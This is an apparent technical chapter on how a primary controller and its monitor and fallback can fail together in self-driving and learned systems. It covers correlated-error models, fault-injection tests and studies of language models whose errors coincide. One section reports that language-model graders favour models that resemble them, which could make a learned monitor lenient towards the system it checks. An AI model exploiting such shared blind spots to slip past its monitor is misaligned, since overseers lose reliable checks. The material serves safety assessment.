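*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a ready-made fallback by training two policies side by side. The primary learns to maximise its reward, and the fallback learns to minimise the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The primary's action is executed only if the fallback could take over afterwards with a risk below a set limit.

One version of the method estimates the dynamics by counting. If braking in a certain state stopped the car in 90 of 100 attempts, the estimated probability is 0.9. The safety proof requires these estimates to be within ε′/H of the true probabilities for every state and action, where H is the number of steps the monitor looks ahead and ε′ is no larger than the risk allowed per step. With ε′ = 0.01 and H = 20, the largest permitted error is 0.0005. If ice reduces the true probability from 0.9 to 0.4,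 the error is 0.5, which is 1,000 times the permitted maximum.

A further theorem shows that meeting this requirement takes on the order of (H/ε′)²|S| log(|A||S|/δ) visits to each combination of state and action, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ sets how often the guarantee may fail. In this example, (H/ε′)² alone is 4 million. The theorem also assumes that the system doesn't change between visits, so visits on dry roads count towards the total even if the road has since frozen.

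Another version of *RECREG* has no dynamics model and learns the risk of each action directly. This removes the shared model, but the same transitions still update the primary, the fallback and the risk estimate.

For systems with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a neural network that compresses each image into a compact code and predicts how the code will change. The primary and fallback policies both take this code as input, and the monitor predicts danger by running the same network forward. In tests on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out, the method got more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low rate of violations. But if the code omits a rare kind of obstacle, the primary, the fallback and the monitor all lack that information. In the Gaussian process method, by contrast, the fallback comes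 from another source.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors caused by having too few samples. For each transition, the method calculates an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. Its shield allows only behaviour that would be safe under the worst probabilities in those intervals. The shield restricts the primary controller's choices and has no separate fallback.

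The shield was tested on two variants of three simulated tasks. Shields that used single estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce, while the interval-based shields met it. Each result came from 15 evaluation episodes repeated with three random seeds, which is enough to expose large shortfalls but not to confirm a very small risk.

The intervals do not account for differences between the simulator and the real world. If a simulated car never skids in 1,000 attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of a skid runs from 0 to 0.37 per cent. After 20,000 attempts without a skid, the upper end falls to 0.02 per cent. If the real car skids on 5 per cent of attempts, the true probability is far outside both intervals and the proof no longer applies. More simulator data therefore makes the shield less restrictive but leaves less room for simulator error.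 In the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the same simulator supplied the shield's samples and the primary's training data, so skids missing from the simulator would have been missing from both.

### Do separately trained models make separate mistakes?

Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that buying the primary and the fallback from different companies prevents common-mode failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong.

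| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 13 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 71 | 14,042 | 33 per cent | 60 per cent |

Models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more in the larger group and 2 points more in the smaller one. A shared base architecture added about 8 points in the larger group, where the researchers had that information. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. In the smaller group, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5 points, more than sharing a company did.

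One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Having different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that two models have different origins.

For controllers, it matters more whether both fail on the same occasion than whether they make the same mistake. If the primary swerves the wrong way and the fallback brakes too late, their errors differ but the car still crashes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an older measure, *error consistency*, that captures this. Let c_obs be the fraction of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the fraction expected if their errors were independent. Error consistency is then

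k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

If both models are right 90 per cent of the time, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the measured c_obs is 0.88, k is 0.33, and both models fail in 4 per cent of cases instead of the 1 per cent expected if they failed independently.

Goel and colleagues introduce another measure, CAPA, which also accounts for whether the wrong answers match and how much probability each model gave them. CAPA is more useful when the monitor compares two outputs, because that comparison doesn't detect identical mistakes.

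The researchers also had nine language models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. A learned monitor could be too lenient towards a primary controller for the same reason if the two had similar training.

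These results show that different companies and architectures are not enough to establish independence, but the figures can't be used as estimates of the correlation between a planner and its fallback. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, and these tests asked them separate questions, whereas a controller's errors can build up or cancel out over a journey. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer would appear to share an error if the key were wrong. An assessor therefore has to measure how often the actual pair of controllers fail together.

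### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Some monitors run several networks, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose five networks learned braking from the same dry-road recordings and predict decelerations of 6.8, 6.9, 6.9, 6.8 and 7.0 m/s². On ice, they receive the same speed and brake command and make the same predictions. The predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.07 m/s², although their average is wrong by 5.4 m/s².

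The average squared error of an ensemble's members equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Disagreement measures only the variance. Different random starting weights can make the members disagree, but a gap in their shared data can move all their predictions in the same direction.

This can also happen when the input is unusual. If all five networks learned from recordings in which every large, pale, flat area was sky, they may all classify the roof of an overturned white lorry as sky.

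Majority voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but it was often outvoted. The test did not separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, so it does not measure how much worse the problem gets outside the training data.

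### Training the primary can weaken the monitor

Further training of the primary can also make a fixed monitor less useful, even if the two share no data or sensors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it during training. Their monitor was a conventional program that used lidar, which the network did not use, to detect obstacles and brake.

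They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, ending each run when the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the recorded journeys and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The monitor's *coverage* was the share of crashes it prevented.

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
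|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76 per cent | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57 per cent | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75 per cent | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60 per cent | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second when it drove alone, but 18 per cent more often with the monitor. Extra training had mostly eliminated crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the remaining ones were harder to prevent. An assessor who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version across all traffic levels, but the measured average was 0.174.

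Terrosi and colleagues caution that their simulated car was immature and crashed far more often than a real product would. Their method also kept the monitor from causing crashes, as it might by braking needlessly in front of another car. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not that it is common. The monitor made every version safer, so the results don't justify removing it.

Training the primary with the monitor switched on could strengthen the effect. In *RECREG*, an action that the monitor rejects receives a value of zero, so the primary learns to avoid it, but a dangerous action that the monitor wrongly approves can keep its high value. The primary's remaining errors should therefore concentrate in situations the monitor misjudges. Terrosi and colleagues had already asked in 2022 whether using a monitor's alerts in training would further reduce the monitor's coverage.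 The main results in *RECREG* measure the safety of the whole system, so they do not settle the question.

### A checklist for learned controllers

An assessor can add the following checks to the dependency graph whenever the primary, the monitor or the fallback contains anything learned from data.

1. Trace the data. Record where, when and in what conditions someone collected each dataset, and which components learned from it. Then list the foreseeable situations that are missing from all the datasets, because separate fleets can have the same gap.
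2. Trace the simulators. Record each simulator's version and the origin of its models of tyres, sensors and other road users. Two simulators that take their tyre model from the same source count as one simulator where grip is concerned.
3. Look for shared pretrained parts. Companies often start from an existing network and train it further, so two products may contain the same image-processing layers. Ask suppliers for this information, and treat a refusal to answer as a possible common ancestor.
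4. Find out who or what labelled the data. If one network labelled the recordings for both controllers, both may have learned its mistakes. Two teams of people can also produce the same error if their instructions tell them to ignore objects below a certain height.
5. Test both controllers on a change that neither team used for training or tuning, such as a slippery road. Run them through the same scenarios, starting the fallback from the states in which the monitor would hand over, and record which controllers failed in each run. Separate failure totals do not reveal the overlap. If either team uses the results to improve its controller, choose a new change for the next test, and repeat the test with the monitor in place whenever anyone retrains the primary.

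## Estimating the chance that both controllers fail together

Safety targets are usually numbers, so an assessor has to estimate how often the primary and the fallback fail on the same occasion. In reliability engineering, a *demand* is an occasion that requires a safe response, such as a lorry stalling in front of a car. A *channel* is a subsystem that should be able to keep the whole system safe by itself, and its *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Here the primary is one channel. The monitor and the fallback together form the other, because both have to work to keep the system safe if the primary fails.

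### The error of multiplying

Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a joint failure once in 100 million demands, but this is correct only if the channels fail independently. If each channel fails with probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each controller fails with probability p = 0.0001 and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.01, the probability that both fail together is about one in a million, or 100 times the product of their individual probabilities. Even this small correlation raises the chance that one controller fails when the other does from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent.

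The relative error grows as the channels become more reliable, because the first term shrinks with the square of p and the second only in proportion to p. For channels this reliable, the joint failure rate is at most twice the product of the individual rates only if the correlation is below about 0.0001. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) therefore warns against claiming one failure in a million for a pair of channels that each fail once in a thousand.

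### Why separately built channels fail together

Two teams that never communicate can still build channels whose failures are correlated. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) attributes this correlation to some demands being harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a channel fails on demand x, if we pick the channel at random from all those that developers might have built. Eckhardt and Lee define independent development as picking two channels separately in this way. On any one demand the two then fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, we average this over all the demands the system will meet:

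P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product a naive calculation would give. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every demand is equally hard and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard. Each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on one in 10,000 of the rest, and within each group the two channels fail independently. Each channel then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11 per cent, of all demands. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 0.01 per cent. That is roughly 83 times the product of the two channels' overall failure rates.

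Once the primary controller has failed, there is a 91 per cent chance that the situation is a hard one, which raises the fallback's chance of failing from 0.11 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

Eckhardt and Lee's algebra for programming mistakes also applies to false assumptions. On ice, the failure probability θ is close to 1 for any channel whose design depends on dry-road braking. An event that invalidates the assumption is an extremely hard demand, and even a rare one can account for most of the joint failure rate while barely changing either channel's own failure rate.

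### When forced difference does better than independence

The formula changes if the two channels come from deliberately different methods, because a demand that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The result is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

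A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than two independent channels would.

Suppose the hard 1 per cent of demands are the foggy ones for the primary and the icy ones for the fallback, with the same failure rates as before. If fog and ice never coincide, both channels fail together about once in 4.8 million demands, a sixth of the product of their separate failure rates. If one foggy demand in ten is also icy, they fail together about once in 98,000 demands, eight times the product. The joint failure rate equals the product when one foggy demand in a hundred is icy, because fog then makes ice neither more nor less likely. Whether different sensors and methods make joint failure rarer than it would be if the channels failed independently therefore depends on the weather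 as well as the design.

Even the less favourable of these results is about ten times better than the rate for two channels with the same weakness, which fail together once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) say more generally, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that a pair built by different methods can be expected to do at least as well as a pair built by one method if the individual channels are equally reliable on average. However, they doubt that anyone could justify claiming a negative covariance for a real system.

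Using a different method in the fallback can also make joint failure more likely if that method is worse. If the fallback failed in a fifth of foggy demands as well as on ice, the pair would fail together at least twice as often as two channels built like the primary.

### What the multi-version experiments found

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million randomly generated cases, and the researchers compared its 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program.

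Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, including six that never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes resembled the false assumptions in earlier examples. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot one of these two cases. This second mistake made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

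However, programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but two or more of those programs failed together only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that many joint failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. An assessor who looked only for matching mistakes in two controllers would have missed these faults.

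The criticisms had come mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the development process casual, and that their own experiment had produced only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs, which the UCLA team had not analysed. They added that their programs failed on average only 0.07 per cent of the time, less often than those in the other experiments that reported a rate. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also tested for independence and rejected it.

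The critics may be right that a stricter process would reduce the number of joint failures. That is a reason to measure the number for each system, but it doesn't justify assuming that the two controllers fail independently.

According to the reply, a single program in the experiment failed on average about once in 1,400 cases, while three programs that voted failed about once in 25,000. Voting therefore made the system much more reliable, but if the programs had failed independently, the group of three would have failed only about once in 900,000 cases. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

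Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification, which people around the world had submitted to an online programming competition. Ashmore and colleagues, who date the study to 2006, report that using different programming languages made the programs more diverse. For example, programmers were more likely to write a certain kind of loop incorrectly in C than in Pascal. Ashmore and colleagues also report that the benefit of having several versions shrank as the individual versions became more reliable.

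The difficulty model suggests why. In the example with 1 per cent of hard situations, suppose each channel at first also fails in one in 100 easy situations. Adding a second channel then makes failures about 55 times rarer. If developers reduce the failure rate in easy situations to one in 10,000 but leave it unchanged in hard ones, each channel fails a tenth as often, but adding a second one makes failures only 11 times rarer. Terrosi and colleagues tested a monitor that lost coverage in a similar way, because extra training had mostly removed the crashes the monitor could prevent.

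Students and hobbyists wrote the programs in these studies, so the results may not carry over to aircraft software. Ashmore and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment in which professional programmers built a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. Its design resembled Simplex in that an acceptance test checked the first program's output, and a second program ran if that output failed the test. This dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 per cent. The experimenters thought that their prototype recovery mechanism had lowered this figure, so we can't attribute all of the other 57 failures to mistakes that the two programs shared.

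Operating experience is encouraging, but it is hard to derive a probability of joint failure from it. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2011 that Airbus flight control systems had flown extensively with apparently no critical failure where the software was diverse. A 2008 A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, came from a software algorithm that had no diverse backup and was meant to reject false spikes in angle-of-attack readings.

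Experiments of this kind are becoming cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program, and that people have started generating many programs from the same specification. Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so programs written by different models may share mistakes too.

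### The beta factor

Many safety calculations describe dependence with a single number. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a channel's failures that strike both channels. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with probability of about

βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the chance that both controllers fail together is about one in 100,000. The second term adds less than a thousandth of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and β, and an assessor needs a good reason for the chosen β.

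Engineers estimate β for hardware from records of how often similar parts have failed together, or from checklists that score a design on factors such as physical separation and maintenance. These methods work reasonably well because causes such as heat, vibration and damp are similar across installations. Identical parts also tend to wear out at different times. But β is 1 for a fault in identical programs with identical inputs, such as the overflow in Ariane 5's two inertial units.

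For a wrong assumption, β depends on where the equipment operates. Suppose a car's two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, and ice always defeats both. β is about 1 per cent in a warm city where one demand in 100,000 happens on ice, and about 91 per cent in a cold city where one demand in 100 does. A value measured in the warm city would therefore be badly wrong for the same car in the cold one.

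β can also change when engineers improve the channels. In the earlier example with easy and hard situations, reducing failures in the easy ones raises the correlation from 0.007 to 0.09. An assessor who kept the old value after the improvement would predict about an eleventh of the true number of joint failures.

Eckhardt and Lee objected to describing dependence between programs by a single correlation coefficient because the chance of failing together probably varies with the input. The aviation software standard DO-178C notes that engineers usually can't measure how dissimilar two programs are, or how much protection the difference gives. Engineers therefore usually treat dissimilar software as protection on top of the standard's other requirements.

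### Four designs for a highway pilot

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), from the University of Florence and the company TTTech Auto, applied something close to a beta factor to whole self-driving systems. In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, they compared four designs for a highway pilot, which drives a car without human supervision, and modelled how component failures lead either to a controlled stop or to an unsafe outcome.

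| Design | How it works | Result with standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete driving channels vote | Ran longest before stopping, unless the channels often disagreed |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | One monitor checks both the primary and the fallback, and the car stops after the first failure | Second safest over 35,000 hours, but stopped early |
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | The primary and the fallback each have their own monitor | Safest over 35,000 hours, but more likely to end unsafely in the long run |
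| AD-EYE | A monitor sets limits for the primary, and nothing checks the fallback's output | Most likely to end in a safe stop in the long run |

Every complex component, such as a driving channel or a monitor, failed at a rate of once in 100,000 hours. Common causes, which made two or more components fail at once, accounted for 12.5 per cent of that rate. The researchers also tried 5 and 20 per cent but never zero, so the study compares weaker and stronger common causes but doesn't show the effect of removing them.

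Changing this share made little difference. The ranking by operating time stayed the same, and each design's balance of safe and unsafe endings stayed almost exactly the same. The average operating time rose when common causes became more important. In the model, a design with three complex components has three sources of individual failures but only one source of common-cause failures, so moving part of the failure rate from the three to the one reduces the total number of failures.

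Common causes could still matter more than this suggests, because the model leaves out several ways they could act. If no driving channel is usable, the modelled car makes a stop it planned in advance, which works 85 per cent of the time whatever caused the failure. In reality, an event such as ice could disable the driving channels and also make the planned stop fail. The model also assumes that the simple components that choose between channels have no common causes of failure. Finally, it uses a fixed failure rate for every hour of driving, so it can't represent an icy night when failures become more likely across the whole system.

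Drago and colleagues present their results as a comparison between designs, not as predictions. Their settings are preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group, and they did not check the results against real vehicles. The study can show how each design responds to failures. For example, the layer-wise and voting designs keep driving after some failures, so they became more likely to end unsafely when a larger share of failures produced wrong commands instead of silence. But the study can't supply the joint failure rate for a particular car, because the share of common causes is one of its inputs.

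### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, builds one perception subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. It argues that this makes them more independent, so the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. The company can then validate each subsystem separately against a much less demanding target than the whole system has to meet.

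Using separate sensors for the two controllers has good support. It is a clear case of forced difference, and some conditions that are hard for a camera, such as darkness or low sun, are easy for radar and lidar. Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, the chance that such a pair fails together can even be lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Multiplying the two controllers' failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the covariance is zero, and using different sensors doesn't guarantee that. Littlewood and colleagues point out that channels measuring different physical quantities are less likely to suffer the same sensor failure, but that this gives no assurance that the software processing the readings will fail independently. Both subsystems could miss an overturned lorry if neither's training data included one, and dense fog can impair cameras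 and lidar together.

Even a weak correlation between the subsystems' misses can make the joint miss rate much higher than the product of their separate rates. If each subsystem misses one object in 10,000, the product is one in 100 million. Suppose the objects the cameras miss tend to be unusual, so radar and lidar miss one in 100 of them. Both subsystems then miss the same object one time in a million, which is 100 times the product. Mobileye's description of its method gives no measured rate of joint misses, which would show whether the product is accurate.

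Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, call a high mean time between failures critical but not sufficient, and also require eliminating unreasonable risk. Even so, any combined failure rate calculated by multiplying the subsystems' rates needs evidence that their misses are unrelated.

### Adding up the joint rate by situation

An assessor can divide demands into classes and estimate each channel's failure rate within each class. This can give a better estimate than multiplying the two channels' average failure rates or guessing β. Littlewood and colleagues describe testing the channels separately on each class. The figures below are an invented example for a car.

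| Situation | Share of demands | Primary fails | Monitor or fallback fails | Both fail, as a share of all demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Rain | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| Fog | 0.9% | 5% | 2% | 0.0009% |
| Ice | 0.1% | 50% | 80% | 0.04% |

The last column is the product of the other three, which assumes that the two controllers fail independently within each class. Overall, the primary fails on about 0.113 per cent of demands and the fallback on 0.116 per cent. Multiplying these overall rates gives a joint failure rate of about one in 760,000 demands. Adding up the last column gives about one in 2,400, which is over 300 times higher.

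The failures may not be independent even within a class, since some icy roads are more slippery than others. But the two channels can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so using the lower of the two failure rates in each class gives an upper limit of about one in 1,200 on the chance that both fail. Dependence within classes therefore adds an uncertainty of only a factor of two here, compared with a factor of 300 from ignoring the classes.

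The table also shows where to spend money. Ice accounts for 98 per cent of the estimated joint failures, although it affects only one demand in 1,000. Halving both channels' failure rates on dry roads would barely reduce joint failures, while keeping the car off icy roads would reduce them about 45-fold.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how complete the classes are and how accurate their shares are. The total leaves out any situation that nobody listed, however dangerous, and the share of icy demands has to reflect the place where the car will drive.

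### How many tests a joint rate needs

The alternative is to test the complete system and count joint failures. If the true joint failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n independent demands is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that q is below one in a million, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when q is one in a million. That takes about three million demands without a joint failure. A test fleet of 1,000 cars that each met one suitable demand a week would take 58 years to meet that many. If one joint failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million demands.

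Testing can show that a system meets a more modest target. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers completed a test of that size for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

Testing two channels separately takes far fewer tests than testing them as a pair, but it doesn't show whether they fail together. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that one channel fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 failure-free tests. Two channels need 6,000, and multiplying their rates appears to give a joint failure rate of one in a million. Showing that rate directly would take about 3 million failure-free tests of the pair. Littlewood and Rushby offer another method for a fallback so simple that it may contain no faults.

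Testing the fallback only on demands that defeat the primary doesn't by itself reduce the total number of demands needed. If the primary fails once in 10,000 demands, the fallback can fail in at most one in 100 of those cases to keep the joint rate at one in a million. To support that figure, the fallback must handle about 300 primary failures correctly, and collecting that many takes about three million demands.

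The count of failure-free demands is also valid only for the system and conditions tested. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every repair, which resets the count to zero. Three million demands in a warm city would provide no evidence about performance in icy conditions.

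## Testing the pair and watching shared assumptions in operation

A dependency graph shows which assumptions two controllers share, but not how badly the pair performs when a shared assumption is false. Engineers can test this before release by deliberately making the assumption false and running both controllers. During operation, the system can check some of its assumptions.

### Injecting a fault at the common source

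*Fault injection* means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system responds. Suppose a planner and a monitor use the same radar. If a tester adds 8 metres only to the distance that reaches the planner, the monitor still gets the correct distance and hands over control in time. To expose a common-mode failure, the tester has to add the error to the radar's output, before the data splits, so that it reaches everything that uses the radar.

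The procedure for each shared item is as follows.

1. Inject the fault at the shared item, such as a sensor's output, the simulated road's friction or the common power supply.
2. Run the primary alone and record whether it crashes.
3. Run the monitor and the fallback in the same scenario, with a stand-in for the primary that never brakes. This tests them even in scenarios that the primary would have handled.
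4. Run the complete system, because components that work separately can interfere with each other.
5. Repeat the runs without the fault, and again with the fault at the primary's input only.
6. Among the runs in which the primary failed, work out how often the monitor or fallback also failed. Compare this with their failure rate over all runs.

In the invented results below, the radar overestimates distance by 0 to 10 metres, with every error in that range equally likely. The planner allows a margin of 2 metres and the monitor allows 5.

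| Where the error enters | Runs | Primary fails | Monitor or fallback fails | Both fail | Monitor or fallback fails, given that the primary failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Planner's input only | 1,000 | 800 | 5 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Radar output | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 500 | 62.5% |

A tester who stopped at the second row would conclude that the fallback almost always rescues the planner.

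The rows can't simply be added together, because the tester chose how often the fault occurred. If the radar has this fault on 1 per cent of real demands, the primary fails on 1.8 per cent of demands, the monitor or fallback on 1 per cent, and both on 0.5 per cent. The second channel therefore fails on 28 per cent of the demands where the primary fails, compared with 1 per cent of all demands.

The fault also has to last as long as the real event would. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that random faults in a driving system never led to a hazardous situation. The software tracked obstacles over time, which masked many errors, and the car braked to make up for unwanted acceleration. Ice lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so a brief fault would make the pair look safer than it is.

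Where a system has several copies of a sensor, testers should make more than one fail at once. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) describes a model with three copies of each sensor and a three-digit setting that selects the faulty ones, which gives seven patterns with at least one fault. Three of these patterns have two faulty sensors. Lufthansa 1829 matched one of those three, and tests that fail one sensor at a time would never reproduce that pattern.

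Tests should also disturb the hardware that both controllers share. *SafeLS* (2023) explains that a disturbance in a clock or power signal can cause identical errors in redundant processor cores, and comparing their outputs then doesn't reveal the errors. Disturbing only one core misses this problem because the outputs differ and the comparison detects the error.

### Studies that tested the fallback as well

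*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest measurement. The researchers tested OpenPilot, which steers a car and controls its speed using camera images. A printed pattern on the vehicle ahead can make OpenPilot's neural network misjudge the distance, so the researchers injected errors of 10 to 38 metres into the network's output. They ran each of six simulated scenarios ten times at each of two starting distances, for a total of 120 runs.

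With the fault injected and no safety mechanism active, every run ended in an accident. Without the fault, 12 of 120 runs did. The researchers then added automatic emergency braking, which acts as both a monitor and a fallback. It prevented 19 per cent of the accidents when it used the same false distance as OpenPilot, and all of them when it had its own correct distance.

With the false distance, the monitor triggered emergency braking in only 23 of 120 runs. Braking prevented an accident in all 23, so the brakes themselves were not the problem. The perfect result with separate data shows the value of an input that the fault can't reach, but the researchers assumed that this input was correct. They didn't test whether a real second sensor would stay correct in the same conditions.

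Fault-free inputs did not make every fallback safe. A learned fallback controller that received them prevented nearly all the forward collisions, but it drove out of its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66 per cent of runs.

The study also shows why step 4 is necessary. When faults affected both distance and steering, a simulated driver acting alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but only 50 to 52 per cent when emergency braking and a software check on commands were also active. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver. Judging by their figures, the software check is the more likely cause, because the driver and the check together prevented only 38 per cent, and adding emergency braking raised the rate.

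A fallback can also fail because it starts too late. *SOTER* (2018) describes 104 hours of simulated drone flights under run-time assurance. The fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. The fallback therefore failed about 24 per cent of the times the drone needed it. The developers believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would avoid these crashes.

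In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faulty route commands that made a simulated car skip checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or run out of time. Their monitor and fallback raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent over 108 runs. The faulty planner alone failed in about 60 runs, and the monitor and fallback prevented roughly half of those failures, leaving 30.

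The fallback came on in all 30 remaining failures but did not prevent them, and 21 of them happened in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was the fallback's limited ability to recover. That conclusion fits most of the cases, but in nine the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. An assessor would need to rerun those nine with earlier detection to see whether the same fallback could have coped.

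The timing of a fault can matter as much as its location. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, made sensors fail in simulated drones, mostly as the software changed flight modes. In one case, the inertial sensors failed at the end of a landing, when the drone was less than 2 metres above the ground. The software detected the failure and began to fly home using satellite navigation. That works at normal heights, but satellite altitude readings are too imprecise for manoeuvring so close to the ground, and the drone crashed when it could have finished landing.

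*Avis* found ten previously unknown bugs in two widely used drone control programs. It simulated only sensors that stop working and report that they have failed, which is the easiest kind of failure to detect. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings would be a much harder test of the monitor.

### When the simulator makes the same assumption

Most of these tests took place in simulators, which also rely on assumptions. If a simulator gives every road the friction coefficient of 0.7 that the controllers use, the car will stop in every test, however many the tester runs.

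*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of differences between simulated and real robots, lists turbulence, physical contact and incorrect parameters among the sources of error. Leaving out such effects can make a controller overestimate how much control it has, especially near the machine's limits, where an emergency fallback often operates.

The simplest remedy is to change the physics in the simulator, by lowering the friction, adding mass or weakening the brakes, while leaving the controllers' models unchanged. Chen and colleagues did this with friction, testing a combination of a simulated driver, the software check and emergency braking that used faulty data. At normal friction, this combination prevented 47 per cent of the accidents that steering faults would have caused, but at a quarter of that friction it prevented 18 per cent.

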